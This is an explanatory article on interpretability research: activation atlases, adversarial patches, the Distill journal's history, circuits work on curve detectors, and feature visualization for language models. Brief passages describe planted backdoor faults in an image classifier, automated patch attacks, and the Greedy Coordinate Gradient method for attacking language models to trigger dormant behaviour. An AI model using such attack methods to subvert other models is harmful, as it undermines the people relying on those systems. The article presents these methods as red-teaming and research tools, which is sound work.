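The team could test predictions drawn from the maps. If a baseball activates a feature that supports the label "great white shark", then pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should push the label towards the shark. When the team tried this, a small baseball changed the top label from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

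Invented logits show how the size of the ball can have this effect. Suppose that each unit of baseball adds 2 to the shark logit and 6 to the baseball logit:

| | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseball | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Small baseball | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Baseball twice as strong | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The shark class starts with a score just below the whale's, so a little extra evidence makes it the top class. The baseball class's score rises faster but starts lower.

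Single examples could succeed by chance, so Schubert ran a larger test of ten patches, pasting each into 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 40% of images. When the team could choose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image, the rate rose to about 50%. A patch could also hide evidence for the original class, so the team compared each one with a patch of random noise.

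OpenAI's announcement reports that noodles in the corner fooled the network 45 percent of the time, and some patches based on multi-use features succeeded up to 93 percent. But it presents the noodles as the more interesting case, because the network had learned to rely on something that often appears with woks but doesn't make an object a wok. Problems of fairness and bias can have the same structure.

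This experiment is the best evidence in the article that an atlas can teach people something true about a network, because the team predicted a mistake and then produced it. The rest of the evidence depends on viewers finding the pictures convincing. But the success rates come from patches that people chose because they looked promising. The test also doesn't confirm the explanation about teeth. A baseball raises the shark's score, but the cause could be the ball's white curve rather than its stitching. Pasting in a plain white ball, or the stitching alone, would help separate these two possibilities.

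Carter's team noted that many class comparisons suggest no such patch, that pasting in an object that matches a picture on the maps sometimes has no effect, and that the test covered only one network. Adversarial patches, whose pixels an optimizer adjusts to force a particular label, work far more reliably. The team also expected a different method to be better for finding such weaknesses systematically. It found the hand-made patches interesting because people had designed them from an understanding of the network.

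### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can only show activations that occur in the sampled photographs. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), makes this argument about all methods that depend on a dataset. The team planted 12 faults in an image classifier. One made the network label any image containing a certain smiley emoji "bullfrog", and it worked 95.8 percent of the time. An atlas made from ordinary photographs would have no vectors from images with that emoji, so a viewer would have little chance of noticing the fault.

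Sampling also hides how the network builds its activations. A layer with 512 channels can produce a vast number of combinations, and the atlas includes only those sampled from real photographs. It therefore doesn't show which channels make up a picture or what other combinations of them would produce. Flattening the space to two dimensions also removes many of the connections between distant parts of the map. The team suspected that matrix factorization could restore some of this structure but had not worked out how.

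Similar features appear in unrelated places on the atlases of different layers or different versions of a network. This makes it hard to learn anything by comparing atlases from before and after a change to a model, so the team considered them inadequate for helping researchers improve a model step by step.

UMAP and t-SNE can also give different maps of the same vectors, and the size of the grid cells is partly arbitrary. If a cell contains the vectors (6, 0) and (0, 6), their average is (3, 3), so the picture shows an even mixture of two features that never occurred together. Smaller cells make this less likely but produce more pictures. Some of the interactive figures use smaller cells as the reader zooms in, which splits the averages into finer ones.

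A clustering algorithm such as k-means would avoid part of this problem, because it groups vectors in the original space and places each center close to real activations. The team tried k-means and two other clustering methods and judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret, but this judgment was subjective and they published no measurements. A grid on a flat map also has the practical advantage that neighboring cells stay neighbors at every zoom level. The article left the choice between the two approaches open.

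### Automated searches for misleading patches

Two later projects at MIT and Harvard looked for pasted-image failures more systematically. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made adversarial patches easier to interpret. They adjusted the internal activations of an image generator, rather than pixels, until its output, pasted into photographs of one class, made a ResNet50 classifier choose another. The generator tends to produce recognizable objects, so people can describe what the patches contain.

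Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained colored balls. The team guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect and pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network, which had assigned "bee" a probability of 55 percent, now assigned "fly" 97 percent. As with the baseball, this result supports the interpretation because the traffic light doesn't contain any hidden pattern that might have made the synthetic patch effective.

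The team also tried a method based on feature visualization and inspired by the atlas article. They found no evidence that it suggested useful features for turning Indian elephants into African elephants. They argued that their own method did better because it takes the original photographs into account, whereas feature visualization shows what supports a class in general. The comparison covered one difficult pair of classes and used the team's own adaptation as the baseline, so it is weak evidence of how a full class activation atlas would have done.

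People still had to look at the patches and think of objects to paste. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed that step with a method called SNAFUE:

1. Generate ten synthetic patches that make photographs of the original class look like the target class to the network.
2. Record the activations that these patches and 265,457 natural images produce near the end of the network.
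3. Find the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, excluding any for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the original class, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

Without the exclusion in step 3, a picture of a shark would be an easy way to get the label "great white shark". The researchers knew of nine successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, three of them from the atlas article. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine pairs of classes, and in most cases the patches resembled those people had chosen.

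The team then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural patches this produced, 6.9 percent changed the label to the target in at least half of the photographs. Pieces cut from real images of the target class did so 10.4 percent of the time, so objects that the network did not rank as the target were about two thirds as likely to succeed. Some failures probably came from the training data, such as cats that changed the label from envelope to carton. Others resembled multi-use features, such as black-and-white birds that changed the label to "killer whale".

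The method did much worse with unrelated classes. When the team tried to get clothing classified as vehicles and traffic signs, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs. The original examples from 2019 also used closely related pairs of classes, so pasting a baseball into an arbitrary photograph is unlikely to get it classified as a shark.

### Later maps

Several teams kept the idea of a map but changed what each point represents. In *DORA* (2022), a point is a unit, and two units lie close together if they respond similarly. The resulting "representation atlas" of the 1,000 outputs of ResNet18 groups related classes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes the 50 images that most activate each neuron of a ResNet50 and uses a version of CLIP to place the neuron according to what those images mean. It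 then groups the neurons with k-means and gives each cluster two labels. Because CLIP defines the space independently of the network under study, such maps make networks easier to compare, which the 2019 atlases could not do.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, stayed closest to the original method. They studied what prevents a feature in InceptionV1 from responding. From 100,000 training images, they selected the 10,000 with the largest attributions to one feature, counting both positive and negative effects. They arranged the attribution vectors with UMAP, averaged them in a grid and generated a picture for each cell, using the same kind of objective as Carter's team. The color of each picture's border shows how strongly it activates the feature.

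For channel 9 of mixed3b, an ordinary visualization of the negative direction suggests that coarse patterns inhibit the channel. But the ReLU discards negative totals, so a strongly negative response would serve no purpose by itself. The atlas includes a region where exciting and inhibiting patterns occur together and the channel responds only moderately. Hamblin's team concluded that the inhibition matters there because it keeps the channel from responding too strongly.

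Since 2024, many maps have used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large set. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, presented a UMAP map of such features for a language model. Goodfire had withdrawn the demo and the related interface by February 2026. PAIR, a research group at Google, made a similar map of 16,384 features for a Gemma language model. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) introduced an interactive collection of more than 32,000 features for the vision model DINOv2.

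Each point in these maps is a feature that can combine with others, rather than a combination that had already occurred, as in a 2019 atlas. In the alphabet comparison, the maps again show letters, though from a much larger and perhaps better alphabet. They make it easier to see what an activation consists of, but their layout doesn't show which features occur together in a particular image.

Carter's team had also imagined using an atlas as a palette, so that someone could dip a brush into a "tree" activation and paint with it. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (Cammarata, Bissell and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool close to this. The tool uses UMAP to map 10,240 features from the image generator SDXL-Turbo, each with a picture that the generator produces when the feature is strengthened. Users paint a feature onto part of a canvas, and the generator adds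 the matching content there. Since single features were often too narrow, the tool also groups them with non-negative matrix factorization, an idea its makers took from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Some pictures on the map are misleading. For example, one feature is active only in the corners of an image, which no picture of an object can show.

More recent work suggests that one direction per concept may not be enough. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun (2026) divide activations into small groups of dimensions instead of single directions, and report that most concepts in the vision models they studied need several dimensions. A tree, for instance, can vary from a sapling to a redwood and from green to red. The accompanying paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), describes visual concepts as low-dimensional curved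 surfaces in activation space. If that is right, a map with one picture per direction breaks each surface into separate points. The paths that Carter's team traced through fruit and crowds may have been partial views of such surfaces, although a flat map could not establish that.

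## The Distill journal, 2016 to 2021

*Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* and *Activation Atlas* appeared in Distill, an online journal that Chris Olah and Shan Carter founded while working at Google Brain. Its articles were web pages with interactive diagrams. The first issue listed in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* is from September 2016, and the journal had published four articles, including the one on checkerboard artifacts, before it formally launched on 20 March 2017.

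OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research (the research arm of the startup investor Y Combinator) backed the launch. Michael Nielsen of YC Research sat on the steering committee with Ian Goodfellow, Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind. In his own announcement in *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) complained that most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s" and hoped that readers would one day do research inside an article by changing a model and immediately seeing the result.

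### Academic credit for explanations

The founders' case for *Distill* was mostly about careers. Carter and Olah (2017) explained on Google's research blog that machine learning had no research venue dedicated to interactive explanations. Much of this work therefore didn't count as a "real academic contribution", and its authors got little support for it. Some wrote a conventional paper around the work to get credit, which meant doing much of the job twice. If a journal published the explanation, universities could count it like any other publication.

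The editors tried to make Distill look like a real journal. They registered it with the Library of Congress and with CrossRef, which issues permanent identifiers for papers, and made sure Google Scholar listed its articles. They also refused work that was substantially similar to something already published, because they didn't want people to treat a Distill article as the blog post accompanying a paper. Academics therefore couldn't first publish much the same article at a conference, and had to trust that their department would accept the new journal.

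Olah had personal reasons too. In 2017 he wrote on his personal site, colah's blog, that he was best at explaining other people's discoveries and that this often felt illegitimate in research. In response, he proposed the idea of research debt, which builds up when researchers publish quickly without explaining their work well and makes a field tiring to follow. He wanted "research distiller" to become a recognized career. He also thought that personal blogs were bad for joint work, because the owner gets most of the credit, and that company blogs exclude outside collaborators.

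Distill offered prizes of $10,000 for clear work published anywhere, funded by a $125,000 endowment. The donors were Olah, DeepMind, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Jeff Dean and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. Olah and Open Philanthropy each gave $25,000, and Open Philanthropy also administered the prize. Brockman and Karpathy (2017), in *Distill*, and DeepMind (2017) promoted the prize in their launch announcements. It drew 59 submissions, some of them lecture series lasting many hours, and the editors had no good way of judging them. In August 2018 they admitted that they had not yet awarded the prize.

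### Review on GitHub

Authors wrote their articles in HTML using Distill's template and kept them in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Reviewers posted their comments there as "issues", the threads that programmers use to report bugs. The repository could stay private during the review, but it became public along with the reviews when the article came out. Reviewers could remain anonymous. Readers could see what had changed since the first draft, raise new objections and propose corrections. The system also automatically built an up-to-date, password-protected version of each unpublished draft, which authors could show to colleagues.

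Distill gave its reviewers a worksheet for scoring each submission from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. Five concerned communication, including the readability of the text and the usefulness of the diagrams. Five concerned scientific integrity, including whether the authors discussed the limits of their work and how easily someone could replicate it. The last was the significance of the contribution, and a better explanation of a known result could count as significant.

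Besides choosing reviewers, the editors helped to redesign figures and rewrite text, because few researchers could design interactive diagrams. This could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and the editors were volunteers with other jobs. Authors often spent more than 100 hours on an article. Sam Greydanus, who wrote *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, an article on reinforcement learning, with Olah, found the process painful but worthwhile. In his commentary on the article, he estimated that writing and review each took about twice as long as for a conference paper. He started again from scratch a couple of times, and the editors spent many hours teaching him.

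Distill editors co-wrote several of the interpretability articles. Editors could not take part in reviewing their own papers, so others served as acting editors. Goodfellow, from the steering committee, handled *Feature Visualization*, Justin Gilmer handled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and Phillip Isola handled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

Distill later adopted rules that require an acting editor to be "at arm's length" from the authors, which is difficult in such a small field. Gilmer, for example, co-wrote the TCAV paper, which used the Google group's code. Some reviewers were well placed to object, such as David Bau, who reviewed the atlas article and had led the Network Dissection study. Qiqi Yan later tested the attribution formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the kind of follow-up that a review should encourage, though Yan may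 have planned it anyway.

### The figures for 2018

In August 2018 the editors reported in Distill (2018) that they had published 12 papers, which had attracted more than a million readers and 2.9 million page views. Google Scholar recorded an average of 23 citations per paper. By that measure Distill would have ranked in the top 2 percent of journals in a standard index, but the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily choose ones that will have an impact.

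More than 6,000 readers had opened one of the notebooks linked from the diagrams, about 3 percent of those who had viewed articles with such links. That implies an audience of roughly 200,000 for those articles. The editors wanted readers to be able to reproduce results conveniently, and saw the notebooks as a step between playing with a diagram and running a new experiment. The figure is encouraging, but it counts everyone who opened a notebook, and some may have closed it without running anything.

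The editors' best evidence that interactive figures can contribute to research came from a single article, which Gabriel Goh wrote about momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient-based training. He discovered gaps in his own understanding while turning his mental picture of momentum into a working diagram.

In the same update, the editors said that they were overworked and that some authors had faced slow, indecisive reviews as a result. They dropped the promise of mentorship and said they would judge complete submissions as they stood. They planned to recruit more editors and perhaps expand cautiously into other sciences, since very few people combined machine learning with this style of writing. As a first step, they had added Arvind Satyanarayan, a data visualization specialist and co-author of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

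### A journal for its own editors?

The harshest outside criticism came in June 2018, fifteen months after the launch, from Kent Anderson, a publishing executive who had founded the blog The Scholarly Kitchen. In a post there, *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), he wrote that it was tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal". He counted 26 authors on its first ten articles, 21 of them from Google, and wrote that 12 of the 26 had been editors. This counts each person once per article, so the 12 were three editors: Olah six times, Carter five times and Satyanarayan once.

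Anderson also doubted the claim, made at Distill's launch, that it was an "independent organization". Google owned its web domain, and he found no sign that the Distill Working Group, its official publisher, existed as a legal entity. The editors and an adviser did not reply to his emails. He thought Google had a motive for keeping its distance, because admitting to being a publisher could expose it to new legal liabilities, but he gave no evidence that this was why the relationship was unclear. In the comments, he noted that IBM and Bell Labs had also run house journals but had labeled them as such.

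The education writer Stephen Downes dismissed the attack, describing The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. Anderson had advised Distill to add a management layer and an editorial board if it wanted people to take it seriously, and Downes replied that they already took it seriously.

The charge about editors publishing their own work outlasted Anderson's post. The lists in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, from ML Anthology's *Distill 2016* to ML Anthology's *Distill 2021*, make it possible to count the articles that had a founding editor as an author:

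| Year | Articles | With Olah or Carter as an author |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 3 |
| 2017 | 5 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 6 |
| 2021 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 43 | 22 |

In 2018 the editors expected conflicts of interest to become less of a problem as the team grew. The share of articles by the founders fell to a quarter in 2019 but returned to about half in 2020 and 2021, when Olah and his colleagues published their series on circuits. Anderson had also written that the journal was losing momentum, but he was wrong about at least the next two years.

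The editors eventually answered that their own articles were one of the good things about Distill. Few people were willing to put so much work into this kind of article, so naturally many of those who did were editors. They said an editor at arm's length made the decisions on these articles, and that they had held back several of them they thought valuable to avoid the appearance of favoritism.

This is a fair answer to the raw count, which can't show favoritism by itself. A better test would compare the acceptance rates for editors and outsiders, but neither the critics nor the editors gave those figures. Public reviews let a skeptic check how reviewers treated an editor's published article. The skeptic usually can't compare that with how they treated outsiders' rejected articles, because authors could keep those reviews private.

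### The hiatus

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced in Distill (2021) that the journal would stop for a year and possibly for good. They wrote that they no longer believed in the theory on which they had founded it. Olah, Greydanus, Nick Cammarata and Janelle Tam drafted the statement.

They gave two reasons. First, publication in Distill didn't seem to change how institutions judged unconventional work. The more liberal ones took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in Distill didn't persuade the conservative ones. Second, the main obstacle turned out to be producing the articles rather than finding a venue for them. Few people had both the scientific and the design skills, and the work took an enormous amount of time.

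The evidence for the second reason is much better than for the first. The editors had counted the hours, and Greydanus's account agrees with theirs. They relied on their impressions for the first reason and described no hiring or promotion cases. Distill may also have been a poor test of the theory, since most of its early authors worked at Google, where promotion presumably depended less on academic journals than it does at a university.

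The statement also describes a conflict in the editors' role. Mentoring had been the journal's largest function behind the scenes, but an editor who had spent weeks encouraging an author might then have to reject the article. Advice often came too late, after the author had settled the article's basic structure. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the author offered them co-authorship. This would have been a fair reward, but it would also have created a conflict of interest and drawn more criticism of the journal for publishing its editors' articles.

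Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals and standards that they couldn't sustain. They had spent more than 50 hours per article on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They had cut back by 2020, but every article still needed significant work, so the 2018 policy had apparently not solved the problem. Reviews had also become slow and much like those of an ordinary journal.

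The editors considered handing Distill over to other people but decided to preserve it as it was, because much of its value lay in what they called a "weird and idiosyncratic vision". They also worried that continuing half-heartedly might discourage someone else from starting a better version.

### The case for self-publication

The editors now recommended that authors publish most articles on their own websites. Physicists already posted most of their papers on the preprint server arXiv, and machine learning researchers often did the same. Self-publication is fast, allows any format and lets authors choose their own reviewers. The editors thought informal comments from colleagues were often more useful than formal reviews, because the authors wanted to move quickly and the colleagues were trying to help someone they knew.

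Distill's editors were skeptical of journal-led review for most papers. Many papers have only a handful of readers, often the same researchers whom journals ask to review them. Distill had published a discussion of one disputed paper on adversarial examples, with comments from several research groups. The editors had found that reviewers put in far more effort when they thought a paper mattered and their comments would count as a contribution of their own. They therefore suggested concentrating review on important or controversial work.

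Self-publishing doesn't remove the main difficulty the editors had just identified, which was the work and the rare mix of skills required. The author still has to do the work, now without 50 hours of help from an editor. A template saves some of the programming, but the author must still design diagrams that make the ideas clear. Informal review also favors people who already know good reviewers. The editors acknowledged that junior researchers may have no source of feedback other than a journal, and hoped to find better ways to help them.

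The editors had a working example in *World Models*, an article that David Ha, a co-author of one of Distill's first four articles, had published on its own website using the Distill template. Because the site belonged to the article rather than to a person or institution, collaborators from different places could share it on equal terms. The editors considered this a simple replacement for the neutral platform that Olah had wanted in 2017. They also counted the template among Distill's achievements, since many people who never published in the journal used it.

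Olah turned to self-publication himself. In December 2021, after moving to the AI company Anthropic, he and his colleagues started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website with long interactive articles about the internals of language models. It shows that a group with enough money, design skill and readers can do without a journal. Few researchers have those resources, so it is weak evidence that self-publication suits most of them. The site is also the regular outlet of one company's research team, so it isn't neutral, as Ha's site was.

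In her essay *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) wrote that Distill still had no successor. If it had been discouraging rivals, as its editors feared, one might have expected a rival to appear within four years. Oderinwale's explanation is closer to the editors' point about effort. A typical article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualization expert, and the small team never made its methods easy for others to copy. She proposes reusable diagrams that authors could embed in their own articles, along with grants and formal credit for explanatory work. The proposal for formal credit returns to the theory that the editors had abandoned, although she would ask institutions to change their rules instead of expecting a journal to persuade them.

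Publishing in a journal also helps keep work available. Distill's articles have permanent identifiers and public source code, and the Internet Archive keeps copies, whereas Goodfire has withdrawn its interactive feature map. The Lucid notebooks have lasted less well, so the easy reproduction that the editors promoted in 2018 is mostly no longer possible.

Distill is on indefinite hiatus and accepts no submissions. The hiatus didn't affect papers already under review, so the last issue came out in September 2021. As of late 2026, the journal's homepage, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, describes it as a journal "which operated 2016-2021" but still advertises the $10,000 prizes.

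## From Google Brain to circuits research at OpenAI

Google and OpenAI worked together on the activation atlas. In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI listed Olah and Schubert as its own authors and thanked Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson as co-authors at Google. Carter signed Google's post, published the same day, as a Google software engineer. Olah had still been at Google a year earlier for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, so he moved between the two articles. Carter moved within the following year. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published on 10 March 2020, lists OpenAI as the affiliation of all six authors, including Carter and Schubert. Mordvintsev stayed at Google, and the article's acknowledgments describe all the team's work on InceptionV1 as indebted to him.

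Olah explained his move in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. After a few years at Google he had a strong and, in his words, "very idiosyncratic" idea of how to study networks, and he wanted to build a research group that would share its work publicly as it went. His manager and Jeff Dean supported him, but all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. At OpenAI he founded a team called Clarity.

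Feature visualization shows what a unit responds to, but the Clarity team now wanted to know how the weights produce that response. Olah had begun trying to interpret them in 2018. If a researcher knows what the earlier units detect, the weights should show how the network combines them to detect something new.

### Three claims about networks

*Zoom In* makes three claims:

1. **Features** are the basic units of a neural network. A feature is a direction in activation space, often a single neuron, and researchers can work out what it detects.
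2. **Circuits** are groups of features and the weights that connect them. Researchers can understand these too.
3. **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

The team modeled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. The team thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might be false.

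The third claim, universality, had the weakest support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Curve detectors are simple features from early layers, so finding them in several networks is little evidence that two networks would learn the same dog detector. If universality were false, circuits research could continue, but researchers would have to study each important network separately.

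### The car detector

Unit 447 of mixed4c is the car detector from OpenAI's Microscope example. Its main inputs from mixed4b include detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. These labels come from feature visualizations and dataset examples, since the weights alone don't show that a channel detects wheels.

The weights show where each part has to be. Unit 447 uses a 5×5 convolution, so a 5×5 grid of weights connects it to each channel of mixed4b. A detection at a position with a positive weight excites the car unit, and one at a position with a negative weight inhibits it. Olah and colleagues found that the unit responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

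A simplified version with two positions and invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the window detector has weights of +2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and the wheel detector has −1 at the top and +2 at the bottom. The last column shows a detector that ignores position and has a weight of +2 everywhere.

| Input | Car unit | Detector that ignores position |
|---|---|---|
| Windows (3) above wheels (3) | 12 | 12 |
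| Wheels (3) above windows (3) | 0 | 12 |
| Windows (3) at the top, no wheels | 6 | 6 |
| Windows and wheels (1.5 each) in both places | 3 | 12 |

Both detectors respond to an ordinary car, but only the second would respond to an upside-down one. The weights therefore give a testable prediction.

The weights also support the labels. If the "wheel" unit detected something unrelated to cars, the weights connecting it to the car unit would be unlikely to follow the layout of a car. But this explains only part of the car unit, which has 12,800 weights across 512 input channels. The three named inputs account for 75 of those weights.

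The weights in the article are also slightly simplified. The team multiplied the weights of the 1×1 detectors, which reduce the number of channels, by those of the larger window:

w[i, j, c] = Σ_m v[i, j, m] · u[m, c]

Here u connects input channel c to the reduced channel m, and v connects that channel to the final unit at offset (i, j). This leaves out the ReLU between the two steps, so the result is exact only when none of the reduced channels would be negative.

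In the next layer, to the team's surprise, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of building another car detector. The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, and that the network can still tell cars and dogs apart later as long as they rarely appear together. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

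On this account, the network had a clean car detector and then mixed it with other features, so the mixing can't simply be a failure to separate cars from dogs. Other researchers have since proposed different explanations for polysemantic neurons. These neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

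A third example, for dog heads, runs through four layers. The network detects heads facing left and heads facing right along separate paths, which inhibit each other, and then combines them in units that respond to both. It could have simply detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The circuit is therefore evidence, at least for dogs, against the view that such networks recognize only textures and loose parts. The team planned to test its account by editing the weights but had not yet published that test.

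### Ten neurons under examination

The team knew that many researchers doubted whether neurons that look meaningful really are meaningful. To test this thoroughly, it chose ten curve detectors in mixed3b, each of which responds most strongly to curves of a different orientation. Curves are easy to draw by computer, and the layer is close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace every connection. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes what the neurons do, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the weights produce this behavior.

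Feature visualization always produced curves, even with the diversity term. This shows that curves can activate the neurons strongly, but not what causes weaker activations. A neuron could also have a second, unrelated function that never appears in an image made to maximize it.

The team therefore looked at the full range of one neuron's responses to ImageNet photographs. The neuron, unit 379, fires in only 11 percent of cases. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

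To reduce the risk of seeing what he expected, Nick Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without knowing their activations, marking each as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve in an opposing direction or unrelated. The labels matched high activations well, but many images that activated the neuron weakly seemed to contain no curve.

Strong activations are rare, so the team also weighted each activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 600 in one of every 100 images then counts as much as an activation of 60 in ten of them. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labeling errors and noise.

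As evidence of labeling errors, the paper reported that attribution revealed faint curves in many of the images Cammarata had marked as unrelated. For each image, the team multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights leading to unit 379, then generated a picture from the result. But this check depends on feature visualization. The previous layer has its own curve detectors, so a picture made from them may look curved even when the photograph barely does. Having a second person label the same images would have been a better test.

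The remaining experiments did not require anyone to judge a picture. When the team rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its response gradually fell and the next detector's rose. Computer-drawn curves allowed finer control. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neurons' responses changed little with color or brightness. Sharp angles also activated the neurons, but less than smooth curves did, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner.

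The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of what the neuron usually responds to, but a poor guide to its exact response to a given curve.

### Writing the weights by hand

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors. The weights from an earlier detector with a similar orientation are positive along the path of the curve, and those from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the same path. In effect, a curve detector responds to small pieces of curve that run in the right direction at each point. The next layer uses the curve detectors' output to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

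If this explanation is right, it should be enough to build a curve detector without training. The team set the weights of a small network by hand and compared it with InceptionV1 on computer-drawn curves. The responses of the hand-built neurons approximated those of the trained ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations.

A working handmade copy is much harder to produce by accident than a convincing picture, and it shows that the proposed method is enough to produce the main behavior. It can't rule out a rare second function, because the copy would lack whatever the team had missed, and the published comparison uses drawings instead of photographs.

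Curves are also familiar, so viewers may be inclined to find them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) addresses this by studying neurons that nobody had expected. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team didn't understand these neurons at first, so it can't have simply projected a familiar concept onto them.

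Together, these experiments are a good answer to the charge that feature visualizations mislead, but only for a few neurons in early layers. The team expected the curve study to take a week, but it took months. The team argued that a visualization and a set of dataset examples are usually enough to identify a neuron's main function, because the visualization shows what can make it fire and the examples show what does in practice. That is plausible for curves, where the first impression held up, but first impressions may not be as reliable in later layers, where controlled test images are much harder to draw. Even in mixed4a, the team took unit 406 for a curve detector with odd side effects until photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans.

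### From images to language models

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 with several colleagues to help start Anthropic, where he turned to language models. He brought with him the ideas of superposition and of features as directions, and he kept publishing long interactive articles. *Zoom In* had expressed the hope that someone could "unfold" a network so that its mixed neurons became pure features. Sparse autoencoders attempt something similar with a larger set of directions.

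The atlas team had hoped for similar methods for text, but *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson and colleagues, 2024) reports that feature visualization had not worked for models that process only text. Text is difficult because it consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced with another token.

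A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and backpropagation can calculate a gradient for those numbers. But a step along the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token. One can instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a token:

predicted gain = g · (e_new − e_old)

where g is the gradient and e_old and e_new are the two embeddings. Suppose g is (1, 2) and the embeddings are (1, 0) for "cat", (1.2, 0.3) for "kitten" and (−2, 3) for "engine". The predicted gain is 0.8 for "kitten" and 3 for "engine". But a gradient is reliable only for small steps, and "engine" is far away, so the real gain could be much smaller or even negative. Trying everything is impossible, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens.

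In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking language models. It uses the gradient to choose promising token replacements, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. According to *ContextBench* (2025), it can find inputs that trigger otherwise dormant behavior, but nothing in the method keeps the text fluent. The results resemble the noise that filled early feature visualizations.

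Thompson and colleagues extended this method with a penalty on unlikely text. Their version, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, maximizes

activation − λ · (average cross-entropy)

where cross-entropy measures how improbable the model finds each token. It keeps a population of texts, each with its own value of λ. Suppose one text has an activation of 9 and a cross-entropy of 8, and another has 6 and 4. With λ at 0.5, the first wins by 5 to 4, and with λ at 1 the second wins by 2 to 1. The method keeps both, so a researcher gets a range of texts. As *ADAPT* (2026) describes it, the range runs from fluent texts that activate the feature weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly.

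*ContextBench* adds two ways to improve fluency. One periodically prompts a language model for variations on the current texts. The other keeps the tokens with the highest activation and has a second model rewrite the words around them. This second model works like the learned priors that researchers used for images, and it raises the same doubt, since it may add a word only because the word sounds natural.

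Most researchers use dataset examples instead. They run a large collection of text through the model and read the passages that activate a feature most. Real text is already fluent, and the search needs no gradients. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that language models can also write descriptions of features, which makes it practical to label far more of them than people could by hand.

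The old problem of the bird and the branch remains, since the top passages for a feature may share something that has no effect on it. Current practice includes some safeguards. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model described each feature based on documents that activated it and documents that did not. A model then used the description to predict how strongly other documents would activate the feature, which tests the description on more than the extreme cases. A model also rewrote documents to remove the described property while changing as little else as possible. Such edits can help separate what causes an activation from what usually accompanies it.

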